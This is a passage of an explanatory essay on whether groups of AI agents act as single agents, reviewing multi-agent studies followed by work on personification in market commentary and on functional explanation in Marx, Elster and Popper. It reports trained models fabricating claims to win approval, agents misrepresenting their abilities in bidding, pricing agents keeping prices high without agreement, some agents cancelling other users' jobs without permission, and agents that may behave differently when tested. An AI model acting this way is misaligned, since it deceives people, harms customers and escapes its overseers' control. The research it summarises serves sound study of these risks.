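The first result mainly confirms that the method works. Under this rule the country maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities, and that sum has the same form as the utility function that Jørgensen and colleagues gave the country. A perfect translation was therefore certain to exist, and the small remaining error arises because the neural network didn't find it. The result for median voting is more interesting because it was not guaranteed in advance.

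Under a random dictator, a country does what one randomly drawn citizen wants. It therefore has a goal on each occasion, but somebody else may decide next time, and nobody can predict who. Saying that the country "wants" less pollution treats the wishes of the last citizen drawn as if they were permanent.

The same citizens took part in all three versions, so only the way of deciding can explain the difference between the versions. Someone could study all 1,000 people in detail and still not know whether it made sense to talk about what their countries wanted. The same is probably true of AI agents. Ten models might act as one agent under a coordinator that weighs their reports, but not under one that picks a report at random. However, these countries had only one number to choose. If they also had to settle taxes and schools by majority vote, majorities could prefer A to B, B to C and C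 to A, and median voting might do much worse.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

A team can also be more than the sum of its members in ways that have little to do with whether it can be predicted as one agent. *From AGI to ASI* lists as an open question how much, if anything, a group of similar language models gains from being a group. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for one possible sign of such a gain, information about the group's future that its members provide only jointly. Information theorists call this synergy. If two switches control one hallway light, for example, you can work out whether the light is on from their positions together, but either position alone gives you no information about it.

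Riedl used a game that other researchers had designed for groups of people. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and they win if their guesses add up to a hidden number. They can't communicate and don't know how many others are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the hidden number is 127. If all ten guess 13, the total is 130, and if they all drop to 12, it is 120. They can alternate like this until the game ends, unless some start to behave differently. They would win if seven guessed 13 and three guessed 12.

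Two hundred groups played the game under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third gave the agents characters and told them to think about what the others might guess and to complement it.

One of Riedl's measures of synergy is

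One way to test whether a group of AI agents acts as one agent is to take the information that the group's present error gives about its next error, then subtract the sum of the information that each agent's present guess gives about that next error.

A positive score means that the total predicts the future better than the separate guesses can explain. The score can miss real synergy. If all ten agents move together, each guess gives much the same information, and the formula subtracts it ten times. Riedl therefore also measured synergy in pairs of agents and studied how well trios predicted the group's next error, comparing the results with those from shuffled versions of the same data.

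The typical score was above zero with all three prompts, even after correcting for chance and for trends over time. But this evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed a significance test that about 5 per cent should pass by luck.

The difference between prompts was clearer in trios. Three agents' guesses gave information about the group's next error with the third prompt, but practically none with the first two. A third agent added almost no information beyond the most informative pair, which suggests that the agents were mostly adjusting to the group's total rather than forming more complicated combinations. Agents with characters also settled into more distinct habits, especially when they were thinking about the others.

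The results don't fully support Riedl's conclusion that the third prompt turned a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed unit. Groups given the third prompt were not significantly more successful than the rest. In the main test on pairs, only 18 per cent of them showed significant synergy, against 44 per cent of the groups given characters alone, although a stricter analysis favoured the third prompt. Every agent's prompt also included an instruction to help the group reach the number, so the group didn't come up with the goal itself. Riedl also points out that very simple systems can have synergy, so it isn't evidence of sophisticated thinking.

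Synergy did seem useful when combined with redundancy, meaning overlap in the information that different agents provide. Groups with both did better, but neither predicted success by itself. A good group needed members who worked toward the same goal without all doing the same thing.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups running the small Llama 3.1 8B won between 5.5 and 14 per cent of their games, depending on the prompt, while groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash won between 60 and 75 per cent. Agents running Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, sometimes got stuck. After 8 had been too low and 9 too high, an agent would reason that no whole number lies between them and start rereading the instructions, without considering that the other agents might have changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a line telling the agents to repeat their last guess if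 they kept reconsidering. Models have improved a great deal since then and may play the game much better.

The experimenter could come closer to testing for a collective agent by replacing one of the ten agents, halfway through the game, with a program that guesses 30 every round, and later changing the program's guess. If the other nine make up the difference both times, then the assumption that the group is trying to reach the number has correctly predicted something that the earlier rounds alone couldn't have shown.

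### Would competition make AI companies coherent?

Some legal scholars think the right laws would cause groups of AI agents to become coherent agents, without anyone having to test them first. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the practical difficulty of tracing a decision to a particular AI agent. In its imagined case, someone asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' AIs. Three months later, the FBI comes to the person's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which of them decided to use it.

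Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalize AIs themselves, as well as their owners, which works only if the penalty reaches the right target. They compare this to punishing identical twins. If one twin is always blamed for what her sister does, and the sister doesn't care about her, punishment deters nobody. If both twins are happy as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both. Deterring a swarm of AI agents therefore requires knowing which of them share goals.

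One proposed solution is an "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. The company would hold the money, property and computing power its agents need, and would act only through a secure digital key. Whichever AI holds the key could give others limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100, and the law would treat whatever they do with those permissions as the company's own act.

According to Arbel and colleagues, two forces would then give each company a coherent set of goals. The first is the key-holder's caution. Suppose that one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key and gives the second full control, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, and no court will get it back. The key-holder will therefore give wide powers only to AIs that it expects to share its goals, and give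 the rest small, supervised jobs. The second force is selection. Companies that hand out powers carelessly waste their resources until they can no longer pay for the computing that keeps their agents running.

This argument relies on an analogy with ordinary firms, which supports it only in part. Human managers have the same reasons for caution, yet they still buy paintings at the shareholders' expense, and badly run firms can survive for decades. Selection also removes companies that run out of money, which needn't be the ones with conflicting goals. A company whose agents disagree about everything could survive on a valuable patent. But selection might work faster on A-corps than on human firms, because an A-corp could go bankrupt within days, and rivals could copy a successful one's agents exactly, which they can't do with a good manager.

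Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models respond to changing legal penalties. At most, this shows that individual models respond to incentives. To test whether a group of agents acts as one, researchers could set up several hundred companies in a simulated market, each run by agents with partly conflicting instructions. Companies that ran out of money would close in half of the market, while in the other half the researchers would secretly top up their funds. After many rounds, the researchers would change prices and fines, then check whether they could predict each company's response better by modeling the company as a single agent or by modeling its agents separately.

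If selection is what makes a company act as one agent, the one-agent model should improve mainly in the half where companies can fail. If the key-holders' caution is enough, the model should improve in both halves. If it improves in neither, the claim is probably wrong. The researchers would also have to replace some of the agents during the test, because Arbel and colleagues' argument depends on companies having goals that outlast their members.

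### Looking for the goal inside the group

Even a perfect score on the test by Jørgensen and colleagues would not show whether the group holds its goal or only behaves as if it did. Alexander's polluted lake would pass, although nobody on the lake has the number of unfiltered farms, *k*, as a goal. An imaginary agent that chose *k* to maximize (299 − fee) × *k* would respond to any fee just as the thousand farmers do, and its goal is not trivial.

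Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say there may be more to agency than predictable, goal-driven behaviour. Arbel and colleagues also call their approach behaviourist. For their purposes, it is enough that a company responds to fines, whether or not anything inside it represents a goal. But that isn't enough for an operator who wants to know whether a group will look for a way around a new rule. Testers could block the group's usual route and watch what happens, but they can't try every obstacle. Capable agents may also recognize a test and behave differently during it.

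The philosophical paper *Explaining collective agency* objects to treating organized groups as black boxes. It argues that explaining what a group does requires knowing what its members believe and intend. This is hard to find out for a large human organization, whose members have unrecorded conversations and forget what they said. It can be easier for a group of AI agents, because the operator can often read all their messages and shared files.

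The operator can also test the group by changing its written plan. Suppose a hospital's three agents share a plan that includes the line "never run out of gloves". The operator could secretly delete that line from every copy and then cut off the usual supplier. If the team lets the gloves run out, but finds a new supplier when the line is restored, the written plan was part of how the team held its goal. If it finds a new supplier even without the line, the goal may be stored somewhere else, perhaps in the agents' training, or each agent may just be doing its own job.

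## What happens when AI agents compete or work in teams?

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents hundreds of times and change one thing each time, which nobody can do with a real company or market. In 2025 and 2026, they used this method to study agents that wrote advertisements, built software in teams, shared a budget and set prices. Most of these experiments found some harm that nobody had asked for, but competition caused less of it than the talk of Moloch would suggest.

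### Pitches, speeches and posts

El and Zou (2025) named their paper *Moloch's Bargain* after the demon in Alexander's essay. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news stories. They told the models to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people commented on both and each picked one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all of them from character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

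El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever version most of the audience had picked. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each trained model competed against its original form on 1,024 new sources per task, so a 50 per cent win rate would mean no improvement. Llama won about 56 per cent of the sales contests after either kind of training. Qwen won 57.5 per cent of the social media contests after text feedback, but barely more than half of the sales contests after either kind of training.

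A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. These are the percentages it flagged:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
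| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Eighteen of the 20 rates were higher after training than before, but some of the large relative increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by 57 per cent under rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Counts this small are also noisy. GPT-4o flagged 7 of the untrained model's pitches on one pass and 10 on another.

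"Disinformation" means any figure that isn't in the source. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and a trained model wrote 80. That is a real error, but the same test could flag a post that changed "since 1928" to "almost a century".

For sales and elections, the paper's abstract pairs gains with harms from different models or training methods. The sales gain of 6.3 points comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama after text feedback. The election gain of 4.9 points comes from Llama after text feedback, but the increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, where the gain was only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from a single model and method. Correct pairs would still show harms rising alongside gains in sales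 and elections, so the mix-up doesn't overturn the result.

A bigger problem is that the harmful behaviour may not have caused the success. Qwen's largest rise in sales misrepresentation came with a gain of only 0.08 points. Llama did better on social media while inventing fewer figures. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches. Even if all of those had won, they would account for at most 1.3 of the 5.9 points that Llama gained, so most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o didn't flag.

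El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains were larger in sales and elections and about the same on social media. On average, misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent. But the average rise in election disinformation disappeared, unsafe encouragement fell slightly, and the rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71 to 9 per cent.

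The gains seem to carry over to real people. Human raters preferred a pitch by Llama trained with text feedback to one by the untrained model in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent). The comparison doesn't separate misleading pitches from honest ones, so it can't show that people rewarded deception.

### Did competition do it?

On the polluted lake, Steve can't afford to keep his filter on because of what the other farmers do. El and Zou faced no such pressure. They chose audience approval as the training target, and they could have penalized invented claims without losing customers to a competitor. The two messages that competed during training came from the same model, and no rival changed its methods in response.

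The experiment therefore doesn't involve a system that nobody steers. It shows that models trained on approval tend to make more false or inflammatory claims, at least with some audiences, but the researchers chose approval as the goal. El and Zou changed only the training and didn't test a remedy. OpenAI could also block the training, and did so when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, though it accepted the sales and social media versions.

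A real trap could arise earlier, among the companies, if they trained their models this way for fear of losing sales to competitors that did. Researchers could test for such a trap by letting several companies' models compete over many rounds, penalizing falsehoods in only one model, and checking whether it lost its customers.

There seems to be no exact replication yet, but a close follow-up found much larger harm without any rival. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in old cases from London's Central Criminal Court. Another model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Against a stubborn juror, fabricated claims rose during training from about one per case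 to more than six, although each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence to use.

Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward didn't distinguish them from fabrication. Some of the fabrication wasn't deliberate, since the models often failed to recognize their own inventions as false when asked later. Teaching them to spot fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. Training had again produced the tendency, and Wei and colleagues got the best balance of persuasiveness and honesty by changing the training to combine guidance on acceptable methods, a few clean examples and a penalty in the reward.

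In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models acting alone chose a harmful meme an average of 14.8 percentage points more often when the prompt put them under economic pressure to survive. The paper concludes that pressure changes a model's goals. The evidence doesn't show this, because a model that was just following the cue in its prompt would have made the same choices. To show that survival was a goal, the experiment would have had to block the harmful meme and test whether the models found another way to survive.

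Real competition between agents can produce deception too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts while rewriting their own instructions. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result. This is closer to Alexander's traps than El and Zou's experiment is, because the agents found the dishonest strategy themselves and were rewarded for it.

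### Nine coders and a missed diagnosis

Agents can also do harm together when they cooperate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

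Nobody could meet both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis. If the program treats *t* patients, the average cost is

500 + 35*t* dollars,

so the budget allows for 14 treatments. A program that kept to it would miss at least half of the sick patients. Catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams were more likely than single agents to miss patients and less likely to overspend. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents, which means 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

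A better model doesn't always have a bigger gap. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An operator can't predict how a team will behave on one task from its behavior on another, or from testing a single agent.

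The division of labour partly explains this. The manager split the program into eight pieces, and each coder worked on one. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts to check whether any agent had run the whole program on real records, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did this less often. Some coders noticed the failure but ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent.

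Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 points more cases than teams' programs. After statistical adjustment for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points. This fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to help when others could help instead. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so this isn't proof. In the news task, the same adjustment removed only 16 per cent of the gap, so something else must have caused most of it.

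Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work didn't close the gap, even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A shared group chat helped some models and not others. Giving one named coder that responsibility, along with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This table gives the change in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team:

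| Model | One agent alone | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +16 | +19 |

The document worked differently from the lead. It seems to have made each coder more cautious about its own piece, but it hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed failures. In the news task, the lead alone added less than 2 points on average, while the lead and the document together added 8.5.

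A program that treats everybody catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient, so a higher score isn't always better. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably used the single agent's choice as their standard, but that choice isn't necessarily the right one for a hospital.

The teams tended to neglect whatever was not clearly part of any member's job. No team showed signs of aiming to send sick people home, and the coders didn't work around the safety lead. Adding the lead changed who was responsible, but the models' training and the two targets did not change. In ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on teams of Opus 4.1 agents, whose proposals had been less ethical than a single agent's.

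### One agent each, or one for everybody

Unlike the coders, who had a common task, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each worked for a different person but drew on the same resource. *Worse Together* compared these groups with a single coordinator that served everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings and with up to five models.

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but a budget of 100 million. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the highest possible value. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64 per cent, separate agents that could message one another scored 30 per cent, and separate agents that couldn't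 scored 7 per cent.

Larger teams often did worse because most of the agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, but a group score doesn't measure whether the owners of the cancelled jobs objected.

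Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Like the safety lead, the leader was responsible for something that no other agent had been looking after.

But having a leader helped little in another setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading its messages. It had seen the request by the time it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with Opus 5. With no other change, the agents honoured the request 45.5 per cent of the time, and letting only a leader place the order raised this to just 47.4 per cent. A technical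 block on ordering with unread messages raised it to 73.1 per cent.

In a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5's separate agents succeeded in 70 per cent of cases and its coordinator in 85 per cent. In 80 per cent of the separate agents' failures, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was usually not the reason. Many agents booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Firmer instructions about booking and using information from other callers raised the separate agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

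Each of these agents arguably had the goal of carrying out its own user's request, but the group had only a tendency to waste the shared resource or lose track of requests. Even if we treat the group as if it had a goal, it would be hard to name one that predicts both idle agents in one setting and hasty orders in another. The remedies varied too. Having a leader changed who was responsible, the clinic's instructions changed how agents worked, and the block on unread messages changed what they could do. None of these remedies required new training or different rewards.

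Agents can also get in one another's way because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00. Giving all nine agents the same number in their prompts lowered this to 5.12, but giving each a different number raised it to 7.25. The different numbers probably helped the agents make different choices, as people do without trying. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it was given.

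### High prices without an agreement

A price war is a multipolar trap for sellers, but it benefits their customers. The danger in this case is that AI agents will escape the trap by no longer undercutting each other.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four AI agents in charge of four competing firms for 200 rounds. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents saw everyone's past prices but couldn't communicate. Each unit cost 1.00 to make. If all four firms charged 1.33, none could gain by changing its price alone, and each earned about 0.08 per round. A single owner of all four would have charged 2.05 and earned 0.20 per round from each. But if one firm dropped to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each.

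Lee measured how far the firms got from the competitive outcome towards the monopoly one:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Over the last 50 rounds, markets run entirely by Claude averaged 79 per cent on this index, Gemini markets 72 per cent and DeepSeek markets 24 per cent. GPT markets averaged −15 per cent because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly level and customers stopped buying, not because the firms were competing. Each model was its maker's cheapest and ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so stronger models may behave differently.

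Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude firms reached 92 per cent, while markets with one firm of each kind reached 2 per cent.

Treating the Claude and Gemini markets as if they sought monopoly profits fits their behavior fairly well on average, but it fails in some cases, where much of the behavior looks like habit. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, the price at which Gemini always opened. Each firm there earned less than half the competitive profit, so a group maximizing joint profit would have cut its prices. The agents also did little to defend high prices. In the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini firms cut their prices about half the time after a rival newly undercut them, but later they did so only about a fifth of the time. A cartel that actually had the goal of monopoly profits would be expected to punish the rival.

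Earlier work by Fish and colleagues suggests that some agents think ahead. As Garra (2026) describes in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, they had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, then rewound some of the finished runs. When they replaced an agent's notes with a worry about starting a price war, the agent charged more. This is evidence that individual agents kept prices up as a means to profit, but not that the pair held a goal jointly, since each agent could have had the same worry on its own.

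The information agents receive can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. When agents set a price each round and saw the full record of their rivals' prices, customers kept 15 per cent of the gains from trade. When agents saw a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, customers kept 95 per cent. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Their results are a good reason not to treat high prices as a fixed trait of a model.

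However, hiding rivals' prices isn't a reliable remedy. In one run, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it earned 71 per cent of the profit. Differences in patience between agents may protect customers better. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that high prices were harder to sustain when one agent was patient and the other cared only about immediate profit.

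Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory, though it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. The study found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted such software, but not when only one did.

Telling agents not to collude seems to work less well than making collusion less profitable. Garra repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a milder effect. With the prompt that produced the higher prices, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent of runs ended above the monopoly price. A warning in the prompt lowered prices, but they stayed above the competitive level. Making agents pay expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to that level. Lee describes a similar result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who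 found that outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not.

Like the fee on the lake, damages work here by changing the incentives of agents already pursuing profit. Garra's most effective remedy was a new seller that set its prices at random, which pushed the other sellers' prices below even the competitive level for a market with such a seller.

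## How does treating a system as an agent distort predictions and explanations?

Saying that a group of pricing agents "wants" high prices can affect what listeners expect to happen next, even if the speaker means it only as shorthand. It can also make an explanation seem complete when nobody has said how the high prices came about. Psychologists have looked for the effect on expectations in stock-market commentary, where people talk like this every day.

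### Markets that climb and markets that fall

Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, distinguished agent metaphors, which describe a price movement as a deliberate action ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"), from object metaphors, which describe it as something that happens to a thing ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff"). People expect a climber to keep climbing, so agent metaphors might make them expect a trend to continue, even though a share index's movement on one day is almost no help in predicting its movement on the next.

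To test this, Morris and colleagues showed 64 Cornell undergraduates six days of trading on the Nasdaq, three on which it rose and three on which it fell. Each student saw the day's prices at 15-minute intervals, as either a chart or a table, with a commentator's description that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or none. The students then rated where the index would close the next day, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The table below gives the average rating after rising days minus the average after falling days. A score of zero would mean that students didn't expect trends to continue.

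| Commentary | Students who saw a chart | Students who saw a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Agent metaphors roughly tripled the score among students who saw charts, but among those who saw tables the difference was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the wording had a modest effect on students' forecasts, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The corresponding figure for what they thought the commentator expected was about 13 per cent.

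That second figure suggests that the students may simply have taken "climbed" as a hint that the commentator was confident, and reasonably followed an expert. Morris and colleagues reply that a hint should work equally well with a table, whereas it is easier to imagine a climber when looking at a rising line. The reasoning is good, but the evidence is thin. For the students' own forecasts, the difference between charts and tables was not statistically significant, and the effect of the wording disappeared once the analysis controlled for what they thought the commentator believed. The statistical tests also have degrees of freedom that fit 108 participants, not 64, and the paper doesn't explain why.

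The evidence about commentators is stronger. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of the main American share indices from a nightly programme on the business channel CNBC in the first half of 2000. Of these, 569 used agent metaphors and 433 used object metaphors. The more an index had gained that day, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). In 774 descriptions from the following winter, after a long fall in prices, the pattern for object metaphors held up well, but the one for agent metaphors was weak.

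To test whether commentators describe rises as more deliberate simply because they prefer them, Morris and colleagues had 70 Stanford students describe charts aloud. Some students thought a rise meant more local jobs, and others thought it meant energy shortages and blackouts. Both groups described rises as more deliberate than falls. Morris suggests in Columbia Business School's *When Talking Stocks, Mind Your Metaphors* (2007) that this comes from how we recognize living things. Something moving up a hill is probably an animal, while something moving down could be a falling rock.

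If both effects hold outside the laboratory, television viewers will tend to expect a rise in prices to continue but treat a fall as an accident. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may have helped to inflate share prices in the late 1990s, but that is a guess. The students they tested had no money at stake, and experienced investors might ignore the wording.

Other experiments with metaphors have had mixed results. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people were more likely to recommend tougher policing after reading that crime was a beast preying on a city than after reading that it was a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014 and found no such effect. Also in 2014, Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people in a driving simulator trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice. This experiment is closer to the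 case of AI, but the voice may have mattered more than any belief about what the car wanted.

Personification can also improve predictions if the character suits the system. The investor Benjamin Graham told his readers to imagine a salesman called Mr Market who offers to sell them a company every day. He asks far too much when he is elated and far too little when he is depressed. Nobody would expect his mood to last until tomorrow. The mistake that Morris and colleagues describe comes from imagining an agent with a steady purpose, as people usually do with Moloch and capital.

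### Explaining things by who benefits

Personification can also distort explanations of past events. In 1847 Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours. Marx wrote in *Capital* that limits on factory work arose from the same necessity that made farmers spread guano on exhausted fields, because employers were using up the workforce as bad farmers use up the soil. Saying that capital protected its supply of labour can easily leave out the growing workers' movement, which Marx also mentioned.

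The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked this kind of explanation in a 1982 article and in his book *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), although he was sympathetic to much of Marx. Each mill owner gained by working his own employees longer, and many owners fought the law, even if the owners as a class perhaps benefited from healthier workers. A later benefit can't cause a law unless somebody foresaw it or some process connects the two. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Elster wanted to know precisely how individuals' choices bring about the supposed result.

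Elster also complained that explaining laws by how they serve capital is too easy to protect from contrary evidence. People who explain laws this way can say that the state serves capital when it helps employers and serves capital's long-term interests when it restrains them. Elster called this "heads I win, tails you lose". He added that accepting a loss now for a larger gain later is something a planner can do, so anyone who explains a law this way has assumed a planner without saying who it is.

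Elster accepted that an unintended benefit can explain an institution if the benefit helps keep the institution going through a feedback loop, even if nobody recognizes the connection. He thought most writers showed that somebody benefited and assumed the loop existed. His best example of an attempt to identify such a loop was the argument that competition eliminates firms whose habits lose money.

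In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), a defence of Marx, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that explaining something by its benefits doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one. If large shoe factories would be cheaper to run than small ones, that is true before anyone builds one, and it can help explain why large factories later take over. We may know this without knowing whether managers recognised the savings or the small factories went bankrupt. Similarly, naturalists before Darwin had good reason to believe that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, though they didn't know how this had come about.

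Cohen is right that people can know that a benefit explains something before they know how. But they still need evidence, and there is plenty for bird bones. For example, penguins, which don't fly, have dense bones. To make a comparable case about factory laws, a historian would have to show that countries tended to pass them when overwork threatened profits, and not just when workers were strong enough to demand them. This is hard to show by comparing countries, because there are few of them and they differ in many ways, so the historian usually ends up tracing how each law was passed, as Elster asked.

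In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper criticized what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the belief that one explains a war, a slump or a shortage by finding the people who wanted it. He compared it to Homer's account of the Trojan War, in which whatever happens on the battlefield reflects plots among the gods. He thought people had stopped believing in those gods but had replaced them with powerful groups such as monopolists.

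Popper accepted that conspiracies happen, but said they rarely turn out as the conspirators intended. He thought the main job of social science was to explain results that nobody wanted. For example, a man who needs a house in a certain district doesn't want prices there to rise, but he helps to raise them by entering the market as a buyer. Popper credited Marx with seeing the importance of such effects early, and criticized some of Marx's followers for explaining events by the plots of greedy capitalists instead.

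### Three ways to get cheap labour

The claim that the market wants cheap labour doesn't identify anyone who wants low wages or any process that produces them. Specifying a mechanism would fix this, but different mechanisms can produce the same fall in wages.

Imagine 100 clothing factories of equal size. Sixty pay $4 an hour and forty pay $5, so the average is $4.40. Two years later it has fallen to $4.20. That could have happened in any of these ways:

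| What happened | Factories still open | What they pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of the better-paying factories went bankrupt | 75 | 60 pay $4, 15 pay $5 | $4.20 |
| 20 of the better-paying factories copied the others | 100 | 80 pay $4, 20 pay $5 | $4.20 |
| All the owners secretly agreed to cut pay by 20 cents | 100 | 60 pay $3.80, 40 pay $4.80 | $4.20 |

The bankruptcies are a case of selection. No factory that stayed open cut anyone's pay, and the owners of the bankrupt ones may have hated low wages. In the second case, managers looked at their rivals' costs and imitated them. In the third, the owners wanted lower wages. Someone who knew only the average wage couldn't tell which of the three had happened, but the payroll records would mostly settle it.

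The remedy depends on the cause. A minimum wage of $5 would stop selection from favouring factories that pay less. If managers are copying one another, it might be enough to show them that factories which cut pay lost their best machinists. If they have a secret agreement, the obvious remedy is a lawsuit. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe settled one for $415 million after engineers accused them of agreeing not to recruit one another's staff.

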